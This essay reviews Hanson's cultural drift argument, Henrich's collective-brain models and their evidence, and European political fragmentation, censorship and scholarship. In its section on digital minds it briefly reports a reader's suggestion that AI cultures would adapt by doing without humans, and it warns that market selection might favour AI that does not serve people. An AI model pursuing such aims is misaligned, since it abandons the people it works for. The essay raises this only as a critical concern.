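The number of cultures matters because separate cultures make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten cultures has a one-in-ten chance of adopting a ruinous norm in a given century. The chance that all ten adopt one is one in ten billion if they change independently, but one in ten if they all follow the same elite.

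These are rough judgements rather than measurements. When the interviewer asked about an index of cultural variety, Hanson answered that the hard part is deciding how much to weight each kind of difference. He gives little weight to food, clothing and holidays. Fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* marry, work and raise children in much the same way, so they will prosper or decline together, even if they argue. He gives much more weight to differences in how people marry and how many children they have, because these affect which cultures survive. Someone who gave more weight to political systems or religion would see more variety left in the world than Hanson does, though probably still far less than in 1700.

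### An exception for technology

Hanson doesn't think all innovation is in danger. The interviewer's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, quotes him as writing that "we have record rates of innovation in tech and business practices". Hanson's essay *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* also exempts technology and songs. A firm can try a new battery without changing anyone's morals, so one big culture has plenty of variation and selection in batteries. In the interview, he said that a few big cultures should be better at this kind of innovation than many small ones.

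This exception removes most of the direct case against unification. If the aim is better wheat varieties, Hanson's reasoning favours a single large community of breeders. It favours fragmentation only for the things that breeders can't vary individually. Unification could still slow technology indirectly. Hanson's main argument for this is that shared norms reduce births, so the population falls, fewer people are left to invent things, and innovation almost stops. He has estimated that the remaining progress equals a bit more than half a century's worth at earlier rates.

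Bad norms could also do harm more directly, by making research worse. If all wheat scientists came to share one mistaken idea of what makes a good field trial, they might never judge better methods fairly, however many scientists there were. This version of the argument is the most relevant to shared sources of advice, but it is much narrower than the claim that innovation requires fragmentation, and Hanson's evidence about birth rates doesn't support it.

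### Does falling fertility show drift?

Low fertility is Hanson's main evidence that norms have gone wrong. He traces it to about half a dozen cultural trends, such as having children later and giving each child more attention, and is puzzled that they all reduce it. Drift does not easily explain this, because if norms were changing at random, some should have moved towards larger families. A common cause, such as wealth, contraception or longer education, seems more likely. Hanson could answer that these are the new circumstances to which cultures have failed to adapt, but then the fast-changing world is as much the problem as the lack of rival cultures.

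Smith's review distinguishes two kinds of success that the argument tends to conflate. A practice has biological success if the people who follow it leave more descendants, and cultural success if more people copy it. Having one or two children can fail biologically but do very well culturally. Small families may therefore have spread because selection among norms favored them, rather than because selection was too weak. That wouldn't make the trend harmless, since a culture still needs people.

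The claim that fewer people would produce fewer inventions is also disputed. Hanson relies on economic growth models, especially one by Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Boyd and Richerson, whose theory Hanson builds on, think that schools and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics.

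*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a different objection: if a low-fertility culture dies out and a more fertile one replaces it, selection is working as it should, so it is unclear why humanity has a problem. Hanson replied that people value parts of their culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who liked Rome should have wanted to stop a Christian culture from replacing it.

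This concern is reasonable, but it weakens the link between selection and innovation. Hanson expects insular, religious cultures to win, and he names the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Stronger selection would only make these cultures win sooner, and he says that neither values technology or open inquiry much.

This would take a long time in any case. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every 20 years or so. At that rate there would be about 410 million of them after two centuries, a twentieth of today's world population, and about 13 billion after three. The interviewer pointed out that people keep leaving such groups for the wider culture and could do so indefinitely. Hanson answered that people will keep leaving only as long as there is a large, attractive culture to join.

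### Changing norms without losing cultures

Communities sometimes solve their own problems. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was exhausting its fishery. After a decade of trial and error, the fishermen settled on rules that benefited everyone and exposed cheats. Smith stresses that they did this without copying a neighbour or facing a rival group. Groundwater users in California also worked out their own rules, which nearby districts later borrowed.

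Smith adds that a survey of 60 cultures found much the same moral values everywhere, including helping kin and returning favours. That is surprising if punishment can sustain any norm at all, though he acknowledges that groups with worse norms may already have disappeared.

These cases show that communities can escape some traps from inside. But the fishermen could see their catches falling and were few enough to bargain with one another. A bad norm about parenting or scientific merit might do its damage over decades, and millions of people would have to agree on a new one.

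Imitation has similar limits. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of local "gangs" of lobster fishers. Neighbouring gangs can see the antennas on a boat and start using radios too. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it might spread only because gangs without one fail. Imitators also copy things that had nothing to do with success. Hanson's interviewer suggests that by about 1870 other states were copying whatever the British did, and that this is why so much of the world has suits, lawns and football as well as factories.

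Hanson says that people must either restore variety and selection among cultures or find some other process for choosing norms, so he doesn't insist that cultures must die. His preferred process is futarchy, a form of government in which betting markets predict which policies would achieve an agreed goal. By his account, competition between cultures is one remedy among several, whereas the original essay treated it as the only one.

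### The cost of selection by failure

Selection was strong in 1700 because most peasants lived close to starvation. If a village's customs made its harvests worse, people went hungry or died. Hanson doesn't propose to bring famine back, but removing bad norms through failure requires some communities to fail, and the people living in them can suffer. How much they suffer depends on how the failure happens. When a business closes, its workers can usually find other jobs, as Smith notes, and conquerors have often absorbed the people they defeated. Migration causes even less suffering if people are free to leave and somewhere will take them.

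War is the most dangerous route, and it now also threatens people outside the competing groups. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that competition has long favoured groups that were larger and exploited their environment more intensively. The largest societies have grown about a hundred-million-fold over human evolution. A single group can now harm all the others through nuclear weapons or climate change. Waring and colleagues estimate that humanity isn't divided into groups in a way that would let global rules evolve by selection, so they expect more competition to make global problems harder to solve.

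A further difficulty for Hanson is that competition between cultures can destroy the variety it depends on, because groups that win tend to grow and absorb the losers. In his own account of nationalism, states turned peasant cultures into nations partly because an integrated market would make the states richer and pay for a bigger army. If so, rivalry between states helped to produce the uniformity that he now fears. Lasting competition would therefore also need something to stop the winners from taking over.

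### Digital minds

Hanson has considered whether digital minds, meaning human-level AI and emulations (computer copies of human brains), could restore selection. They would solve the population problem, since people could make them faster than the economy grows. For the same reason, their wages would fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevented it, and groups of digital minds with bad norms could then fail as peasant cultures once did.

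Cultural variety is less certain. Digital minds modelled on humans would get their norms from culture, as people do, and cheap communication would push them towards a single culture. But different human groups might manage the arrival of AI differently and so create new cultures. Hanson also expects people to keep AI values close to human ones out of fear. AI systems would then share any drift in human norms, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety.

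According to his interviewer, Hanson doubted that cheap human-level AI would arrive before innovation ran down. AI has advanced so quickly that this is now one of the weakest parts of his forecast. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he suggests that most people object to letting markets run families or governments but seem more willing to let them run AI, and that competition for profit might be strong enough to keep AI cultures from drifting. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs enough to shield them from the market, or fear them enough to tie them to human culture.

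One reader replied that the obvious adaptation for such AI cultures would be to do without humans. Hanson's argument does not adequately address this objection. A market would favour the AI cultures that earn the most and spread the fastest, and those may not be the ones that serve people well.

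## The case for one large, connected community

Hanson exempts technology from his argument because he expects a few big cultures to invent more of it than many small ones. Other scholars of cultural evolution have proposed that size matters because a difficult skill survives only if someone in each generation learns it well enough to pass it on, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

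### Copying the best of many

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In the model, $N$ people have different levels of skill at some craft, such as making fishing nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than she is, because watching her reveals only part of what she knows, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works.

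The typical learner falls short of the master by an amount $\alpha$, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much learners differ. Henrich assumes their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies $\beta\gamma$ above its most common value, where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The best of $N$ learners is, on average, $\beta \ln N$ above the group's average.

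These facts are enough to derive his result. Copying the best person instead of an average one raises the group's average skill by $\beta \ln N$. Imperfect copying then lowers it by $\alpha - \beta\gamma$, which is less than $\alpha$ because a few very lucky learners pull the average up. The change in average skill per generation is therefore

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - \beta\gamma) = -\alpha + \beta(\gamma + \ln N)$$

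Suppose that $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 1, and that a hundred net-makers either all learn from one another or live in five isolated groups of 20:

| | Best person's lead over the average | Average loss in copying | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One community of 100 | 4.605 | 4.423 | +0.182 |
| Each isolated group of 20 | 2.996 | 4.423 | −1.427 |

A connected group of 100 people slowly improves at making nets, while the same number of people split into isolated groups lose skill. Each learner has about a 1-in-150 chance of surpassing the master, so the chance that at least one does is 49% in a generation of 100, compared with 13% in a generation of 20. The isolated groups eventually stop declining because they fall back on simpler nets that are easier to copy.

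Skill holds steady at a critical population size of

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \gamma}$$

which is about 83 people in this example. Above that size, each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69 per generation when $\beta$ is 1. Growing from 100 people to 200 helps as much as growing from one million to two million.

Variety helps too, since a higher $\beta$ means faster improvement. But in the model, $\beta$ stays the same however many people learn from the same master, which advocates of separation would dispute. If connecting the five groups reduced $\beta$ by 4%, the hundred people would lose skill instead of gaining it, and if it reduced $\beta$ by 31%, they would do as badly as the isolated groups. The model also ranks all nets on one scale, so nobody who copies the best can reach a dead end like the potters' six pots.

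$N$ counts the people who learn from one another, wherever they live. Henrich notes that $N$ can be much larger than a single group if its members meet people from other groups often enough. Five villages whose residents visit each other regularly could therefore count as one population. The model supports contact over isolation, but it doesn't show that everyone has to see every idea.

### Tasmania

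Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians had once made more kinds of tool. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared.

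Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. The model can explain both changes, because a population may be large enough to improve an easy skill but too small to maintain a hard one. Henrich estimates that there were about 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, of whom perhaps 800 to 1,000 were potential learners of any one craft.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these tools because they had little use for them in a cold maritime climate. Henrich has a good reply in the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and made barbed spears, bone-tipped arrows and sewn capes. They had also kept in touch with larger populations to their north. But before the seas rose, the Tasmanians were one of many groups that had some contact with each other, which is roughly what advocates of partial connectivity recommend. Both sides of the dispute can therefore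 accept the Tasmanians' decline as evidence against isolation.

### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extends the argument from keeping skills to inventing new ones. It describes a society as a collective brain, in which inventions come from a network of people who learn from one another, much as thoughts come from a network of neurons. Inventions arise through luck, small improvements and recombination. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber by accidentally touching it to a hot stove, but he recognised what he had found because a rubber company had already told him about its problems. At least 22 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus and travelling among islands.

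Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on examples because nobody has studied a random sample of innovations. Simultaneous discoveries suggest that ideas were circulating widely enough for several people to combine them, but they also suggest that people who read the same books may do the same work twice.

In this theory, the rate of innovation depends on how many people each person can learn from ($N$ in the earlier model), how accurately they learn ($\alpha$) and how much their results vary ($\beta$). Its supporters therefore don't want everyone to think alike. In *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), a press release from the London School of Economics, Muthukrishna advises people who want to be more creative to talk to those who disagree with them. He and Henrich cite a comparison of 68 countries in which those with a wider spread of values and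 beliefs were more innovative. They also favour safety nets such as unemployment insurance, because people with this protection are freer to start businesses and form ties beyond their families.

They accept that too much connection can reduce variety, so there is an optimal amount. But they think real societies are still below it, because a network of millions is far sparser than a laboratory group in which everyone sees everyone else. This is plausible for personal contacts, although they don't measure where the optimum lies. A sparse network can also have a few members everyone watches, like Bala and Goyal's "royal family", and counting links would not reveal how much influence those few have.

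### Evidence on population size

Kline and Boyd compared ten island populations in Oceania and found that larger populations, and those in closer contact with other islands, had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship with population size among 40 farming and herding peoples. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) reports that two earlier studies of hunter-gatherers, covering 20 and 34 societies, found no such relationship. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that larger cities produce more patents per person. This may be partly because inventive people move to cities.

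In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the theory altogether. They object mainly to its assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. If people copy only their parents, or only what the majority does, a larger population doesn't become more skilled. They add that people who lose their best teachers could practise more or trade for what they can no longer make.

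In reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, argue that children usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich had already considered such a mixture in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula becomes

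$$\Delta \bar{z} = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(\gamma + \ln N)]$$

When $p$ is one tenth, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical population is still 83. This assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, which seems optimistic. Even without that assumption, 84 learners copying the master in each generation are enough to maintain the skill, whatever everyone else does. If only one learner in ten copies the master, a population of 840 would be enough.

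Henrich and colleagues also object that the negative studies counted the people in each society, when they should have counted the people who shared information. A small band in constant contact with its neighbours may have a large $N$. This objection fits the original model, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure contact separately, as Kline and Boyd tried to do. Otherwise supporters can explain away any society whose tools don't match its population.

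Henrich's model is also more convincing as an explanation of how skills are lost than of how they improve. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's result survives if skill follows an ordinary bell curve. But he points out that assuming everyone copies the best teacher is cautious only when explaining a loss. If skills decline even under that assumption, they will decline faster when people choose badly. The same assumption is the most favourable one available when explaining a gain, so the model probably exaggerates how much a growing population's skills would improve.

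Laboratory experiments avoid the difficulty of estimating past populations. Kempe and Mesoudi gave students 12 minutes to work on a 100-piece jigsaw without a picture of the finished puzzle. The students were arranged in chains of four generations, and each generation could see what the previous one had completed. Some chains had one student per generation, while others had three, each of whom could see all three of the previous generation's puzzles. The number of pieces that students connected rose from one generation to the next in the chains with three students per generation, but not in the chains with one.

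In an earlier computer experiment, groups of 8 or 16 improved simple arrowheads and maintained complicated fishing nets, but groups of 2 or 4 did neither. Muthukrishna and colleagues started their chains with experts at a complicated task and found that skill fell faster, and to a lower level, when learners had fewer people to copy. A study of paper aeroplanes found no benefit from watching more people. Kempe and Mesoudi suggest that this is because people can combine parts of two jigsaws but may not be able to combine features of two aeroplanes. A jigsaw has one right answer, so the jigsaw result supports large groups where knowledge adds up, but provides little evidence about problems with dead ends.

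A game about building totem poles tested both numbers and structure. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, gave 300 students 45 minutes to combine basic materials into tools, use the tools to cut logs and stack the logs into a totem. Those who could see how others in their group had made things did as follows, compared with people working alone:

| Players | Built a totem | Average score |
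|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 181 |
| Three, fully connected | 70% | 774 |
| Six, fully connected | 87% | 1,461 |
| Six, in three partly connected pairs | 100% | 1,275 |

Having six connected players instead of one raised the average score eightfold. Dividing the six into pairs made no significant difference to the average, although everyone in those groups managed to build a totem. Both sides can cite these results, since having more people helped a great deal, while partial separation did little harm and may have helped.

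### Shared information, different choices

A large community could still agree too early, so its defenders need some reason to expect that people with the same knowledge will make different choices.

One reason is that the desire for credit can spread scientists across research programmes even if they agree about which is most promising, as Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 and Michael Strevens in 2003. Wu and O'Connor (2022) explain this argument in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* Suppose that nine wheat scientists have the same evidence, and all think breeding has a 60% chance of defeating the fungus and soil treatment has a 30% chance. Those who work on a successful approach share the credit equally. If all nine choose breeding, each can expect $0.6/9$, or about 7% of the credit. Someone who switches to soil alone can expect 30%. Others follow her until six work on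 breeding and three on soil. Each then expects 10%, and nobody gains by switching, so work continues on both approaches.

The example works neatly because it assumes that the chance of success doesn't depend on how many people try, that people can switch fields without losing anything, and that everyone recognises a success. If breeders controlled the prizes, they might give none to a soil treatment that worked. Wu and O'Connor also cite simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists explored too little, because each could wait and learn from those who did.

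Stubbornness is another source of variety. In 1954 an influential study by Palmer convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they concluded that acid caused ulcers. The study was flawed, but the consensus lasted until Warren and Marshall's work in the 1980s. A few researchers who refused to drop the bacterial theory might have corrected the mistake sooner. In simulations, communities do better if their members are somewhat stubborn or have a mild confirmation bias, paying more attention to evidence that fits their existing beliefs. If these tendencies are too strong, the community splits into camps that never agree.

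Specialist disciplines can also protect unusual methods from pressure to conform. A soil ecologist whose colleagues are all ecologists doesn't need breeders to approve of her field trials. This is close to partial connectivity, and those who favour separation could reasonably cite it as support. But the ecologist can still read everything the breeders publish. She works differently from them because of her training and her colleagues' standards, and seeing less of their data would not help her.

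Wu and O'Connor put most of their hope in funders. Decision theorists have studied how a gambler should choose between slot machines with unknown odds. A good strategy is to play the machine with the best record most of the time and occasionally try the others. A funder can apply a similar strategy to a whole community by giving most of its money to the most promising programme and a little to the rest. Each laboratory can then stay with one programme instead of buying new equipment whenever opinion shifts. If experts disagree about which proposals are promising, the funder could choose among the good ones by lottery.

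Funders can do only part of the work of preserving rival approaches. Businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States, and they may not want to support a rival approach for the community's sake. Researchers who work on ideas that are unlikely to succeed also risk their careers, so Wu and O'Connor think they deserve compensation. Doctors can't ethically give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to preserve an alternative.

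Wu and O'Connor still prefer funding rival programmes to restricting communication, for much the same reasons as Rosenstock and colleagues. They make an exception for brief isolation that helps researchers check a result. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, for example, four teams separately produced images of the same black hole, then compared them. The similarity of the images was stronger evidence that they were accurate because no team could have copied another's mistake.

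They also want companies to share more of their research. In Wu's simulations, a small group that kept its results secret was more likely to reach the truth, since it could learn from everyone else's data as well as its own. The others had less evidence and explored for longer, but only the secretive group benefited from the variety this produced.

### Copying something better

Wu later looked for a way to preserve variety in a well-connected community without asking anyone to use a worse method. She simulated two communities of 100 people on the same rugged landscapes, using the kind of NK problem Lazer and Friedman had studied. In one community, people copied the best solution they could see among their neighbours, while in the other they chose at random from all the solutions better than their own. Between rounds of copying, everyone tried small improvements to their current solution.

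The community that copied the best was ahead early on, but the other community usually finished with better solutions. Adding links made the first community's final results much worse and hardly affected the second's. Much of the harm Lazer and Friedman found in dense networks therefore seems to come from copying the best.

The new rule's advantage was less reliable when people looked at their neighbours' solutions in every round, because they had too little time to develop one before moving to another. The rule also makes a difference only when people can see more than one solution better than their own. In the potters' example, the second village would still have copied its neighbours' six pots, since it could see no other improvement on its own four. Not everyone has a reason to follow the rule, either. When some people followed it and others copied the best solution they could see, the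 copiers did better at first and just as well in the end, so an ambitious scientist might leave the exploring to others.

### The paradox of diversity

People with different knowledge have more ideas to combine, but they find it harder to understand one another and agree on goals. *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, by Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, calls this the paradox of diversity. In their model, a group has to cover $M$ fields, and each member can learn a total amount $b$. A specialist learns $b$ in one field, while a generalist learns $b/M$ in each. With $b = 12$ and four fields, a specialist reaches level 12 in one field and a generalist reaches level 3 in all four. Specialists in different fields struggle to coordinate because they have no knowledge in common, while generalists understand one another but aren't very skilled in any field.

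A larger population can support more specialisation. A small town needs a doctor who knows some of everything, but a doctor in New York can spend a career on one part of the renal system because others cover the rest. Specialisation gives a large community variety even if all its members can use the same library, since people with different training will notice different things in it.

But coordination becomes harder as the population grows. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues observe that large societies deal with this by forming departments, firms and regional governments. A large connected community that works well may therefore look, from inside, like many smaller ones. Keeping variety also means tolerating some methods that are currently worse so that the community can adapt when conditions change. Studies of real organisations can't yet show how much variety is worth keeping, because they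 define diversity in different ways and its effects may be harmful at first and beneficial later.

### Must people who share information agree?

Both sides can agree that rival ideas need time, but they disagree about whether sharing information must lead people to make the same choices. The case for one large community depends on the claim that people can share information and still choose differently.

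None of the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game finished both paths, which seems to support the opposite view. But players in that game had nothing to gain from being different. Copying a good remedy earned as many points as discovering it, whereas in the wheat example each additional breeder reduces every other breeder's share of the credit. The players also had no specialist training, and no funder paid anyone to stay on the less popular path. The experiment is good evidence that variety disappears when people can copy freely and nobody rewards exploration, but it doesn't show that the same would happen in a community that rewarded variety.

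Such rewards depend on institutions. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". This dependence is also a weakness. If the funders, journals and hiring committees of a single worldwide community all came to favour breeding, a soil ecologist would have no other community in which to seek funding, publication or a job.

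## Evidence from history: rival states and shared scholarship

In seventeenth-century Europe, a scholar in trouble with the authorities could often turn to another country. When the Church stopped Galileo from publishing in Italy, printers in Protestant cities published his *Dialogo* (Strasbourg, 1635) and *Discorsi* (Leiden, 1638). Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, tells these stories in a VoxEU column based on his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He argues that Europe grew rich first partly because no ruler ever united it. Hume had made a large part of this argument in 1742. Mokyr adds that political division helped because scholars in the rival states still formed a single community, so his theory draws on both sides of the dispute about connection.

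### Censors, patrons and borders

New ideas meet opposition, including from people whose learning they make worthless. Under a single government, opponents need to persuade only one ruler to suppress them, but in Europe they had to persuade dozens. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, calls this an almost impossible coordination problem. For example, the Jesuits wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy and the mathematics of infinitesimals, but could not do so north of the Alps.

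Rulers also competed for scholars. By 1666 the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, a former student of Galileo, was so well known that Louis XIV of France and John II Casimir of Poland both offered him lucrative positions. Grand Duke Ferdinand de Medici made a counteroffer and appointed him court mathematician. Some rulers wanted prestige, while others needed physicians, tutors or advice on gunnery. Their competition helped science even if they didn't care about its progress, because a scholar with several possible employers could risk offending one of them.

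In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the stronger claim that the most important precondition for modern economic growth was that nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned to Europe. Rome had ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, but no later power ruled more than about 20%. Scheidel examines seven occasions when an empire might have returned, from the East Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon. He thinks a small change in events would not have been enough to bring one back in any of these cases.

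Hanson's argument needs competition, which can end with a single winner but lasted some 1,500 years in Europe. Koyama (2021) notes in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* that by the early modern period, other states combined against any power that came close to dominating the continent, such as the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon.

### The comparison with China

The Roman and Han empires both collapsed, but only China was reunited, by the Sui dynasty in the sixth century. Scheidel calls this difference the "First Great Divergence" and thinks that Europe's economic lead over China, more than a thousand years later, depended on it. A Chinese emperor who disliked an idea could act against it throughout the country. Under the Qing dynasty, officials persecuted intellectuals in what historians call literary inquisitions. The government also influenced what able people chose to study.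 *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) suggests that civil service examinations on the Confucian classics could produce good administrators but not a scientific revolution.

A single court could also end a project by changing its mind. In the early fifteenth century the Ming court sent fleets on long voyages at enormous expense, then stopped when political preferences at court changed. European states competed with one another in exploration, so no single court could have ended European exploration.

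Critics think this contrast is too sharp. Koyama cites Tonio Andrade, who points out that China was often divided and at war before the Qing imposed peace after 1683. Andrade therefore doubts that competition between states explains why Europe had better weapons, though he accepts that such competition drives military innovation. Kenneth Pomeranz puts more weight on the natural resources Europe took from its colonies. He and others date the economic divergence to the late eighteenth century.

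Scheidel replies that European states sought colonies because they were competing. He argues that the other leading explanations also depended on the absence of an empire. He may be right, but this makes his theory hard to test. If historians found that colonies, parliaments or science mattered most, he could count that finding in favour of division. Koyama finds the argument fairly persuasive but says we still don't know "how much it mattered".

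Political division alone wasn't enough to make an economy take off. Western Europe had many states for more than a thousand years before its economy took off, and for centuries much of it lagged behind the most advanced societies in Asia. The Indian subcontinent and the Middle East also had many states for much of their history, and Africa had even more, but none of their economies took off as Europe's did. The city-states of classical Greece and medieval Italy did prosper, but they were too small to keep paying for their defence against larger neighbours. Koyama thinks post-Roman Europe was unusual because its states were medium-sized.

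This is plausible, but historians have very few cases to check it against. Europe and China also differed in religion, kinship, geography and overseas trade, and comparing two regions can't show which difference mattered. European states don't count as separate cases, because an invention in one soon reached the others. Koyama wants historians to study India and the Middle East in the same detail. That would help, but it would add only a few more cases.

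### Did geography divide Europe?

Another difficulty is that innovation might have caused Europe's division, since rich, inventive towns could have used their money and weapons to resist conquest. This is less of a worry if geography kept Europe divided, as Jared Diamond proposed. His explanation, known as the fractured-land hypothesis, is that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline made Europe hard to unite.

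Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Their main results cover 28,822 hexagons in Eurasia and North Africa, including 1,285 in western Europe and 1,415 in China. Each hexagon starts as an independent state. Fertile hexagons get into border conflicts more often, and the winner of a war annexes the hexagon it was fighting over. When state $i$ fights state $j$, it wins with probability

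$$\pi_i = \frac{Y_i}{(Y_i + Y_j)(1 + g)}$$

where $Y$ is the total farm productivity of a state's territory, and $g$ measures how much rugged ground, heat or cold hinders an army. Suppose that state $i$ is three times as productive as state $j$. On easy ground, where $g = 0$, it wins 75% of its wars and loses 25%. If $g = 1$, it wins 37.5% and loses 12.5%, and in the other half the border stays where it was. Large states therefore tend to keep growing, but difficult country slows them down.

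In the simulations, China tended to unify while Europe stayed divided into medium-sized states. Either terrain or the location of fertile land could produce this difference on its own. The location of fertile land mattered because northern China has one large productive plain and Europe has nothing comparable. Europe and China moved towards unity at the same pace only when the researchers removed both influences.

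These results also help to answer Philip Hoffman's objection that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33% of China's traditional farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. But Europe's mountains separate Italy and Spain from France, while most of China's are in the south and west, away from the central plain.

By running their simulation many times, which is impossible with real history, the researchers could tell a likely pattern from a chance one. But the model predicts only borders and contains no scholars or inventions. Its results make it less likely that Europe was divided because it was inventive, but they don't show that division encouraged invention. Geography could also have encouraged innovation in other ways. For instance, the coastline that hindered armies may have helped merchants.

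### A community that crossed borders

Mokyr attributes the lack of a similar take-off in India, the Middle East and Africa to political division, which can leave each thinker with too small an audience. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that Watt's steam engine wasn't worth making for only three counties, but was well worth making for the whole world. Writers face the same problem, since a treatise on astronomy takes as much work to write for twenty readers as for two thousand.

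European scholars had a large audience because they belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters, a network whose members exchanged books and letters across borders, often in Latin. Mokyr considers it an institution because it had rules. The first person to publish a discovery got the credit, and anyone could challenge an accepted belief. Scholars came to settle such challenges by observation, experiment and logic rather than by quoting ancient authors. Rulers hired scholars whom their peers respected, so keeping a discovery secret did little to help a scholar's career.

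When William Harvey argued that the blood circulates, "all the schools of Europe murmured" and condemned the idea, as the doctor Thomas Browne recalled fifty years later, but they eventually accepted it. The Republic of Letters also spread mistakes, such as the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Many chemists accepted this theory and gave it up only when experiments by Lavoisier and his students contradicted it in the later eighteenth century. In both cases, scholars in many countries argued over rival theories and then largely agreed on the better one, as transient diversity requires.

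Both sides of the debate can cite this history as evidence. Those who favour separate communities can point to the many courts, churches and universities that protected different opinions, while supporters of one large community can reply that the scholars read the same books, whichever ruler they lived under.

But the two sides mean different things by separation. In Europe, many rulers could pay or punish scholars, while the scholars shared most of what they knew. Derex and Boyd's remedy game had the opposite arrangement, with separated players but a single source of pay. Europe's history is therefore weak evidence for keeping communities unaware of each other's work, but better evidence for giving them independent sources of money, protection and publication. Wu and O'Connor propose something similar, funding rival programmes that share their results, although nobody planned the European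 version.

The two kinds of separation overlapped to some extent. In the seventeenth century, letters and books travelled slowly, and students in Padua and Oxford had different teachers, so ideas probably had some time to develop apart. Historians can't run an experiment to find out how much this contributed.

### Censorship in Italy

The Catholic Church struggled to enforce its censorship outside Italy, so Italy's experience suggests what might have happened if one authority had controlled publishing throughout Europe. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted the editions of each scholar's works in modern library catalogues, then checked whether the Church had put any of them on its list of forbidden books,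 the *Index*. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index* in 1559. The median number of publications per scholar changed as follows:

| | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| All of Europe | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

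Italian scholars were well ahead at first but fell below the European median in the seventeenth century. The decline was steeper in Spain, which also censored books thoroughly. The figures for Britain before 1540 are less reliable because they come from only 72 scholars.

Italy also suffered from war, plague and the shift of trade to the Atlantic, so the timing alone doesn't prove that censorship was responsible. Blasutto and de la Croix therefore built a model in which each generation of authors takes ideas from the previous one's books. If the Church bans an unorthodox book, the next generation can't build on it. The remaining unorthodox books then compare less well with orthodox ones, so printers publish fewer of them, and the generation after that has even fewer to build on.

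They estimated that the Church censored about 18% of unorthodox work. In the model, this reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52% in 1470–1550 to 29% in 1680–1750. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. This doesn't mean 43% more publications, because the measure uses logarithms to keep a few very prolific authors from dominating the average. About half of the effect came from talented people moving into safer subjects. The same measure would have been only 12% higher if Italian incomes had stayed level after 1470 instead of falling by about a fifth.

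These estimates suggest that a censor can do great damage while banning fewer than one unorthodox book in five, because the bans also change what people choose to work on. But the 43% depends on the model rather than on a comparison of similar places with and without censorship. War and plague enter the calculation only through their effect on incomes. The catalogues also include editions printed after an author's death, so the counts partly measure how popular an author was with later publishers.

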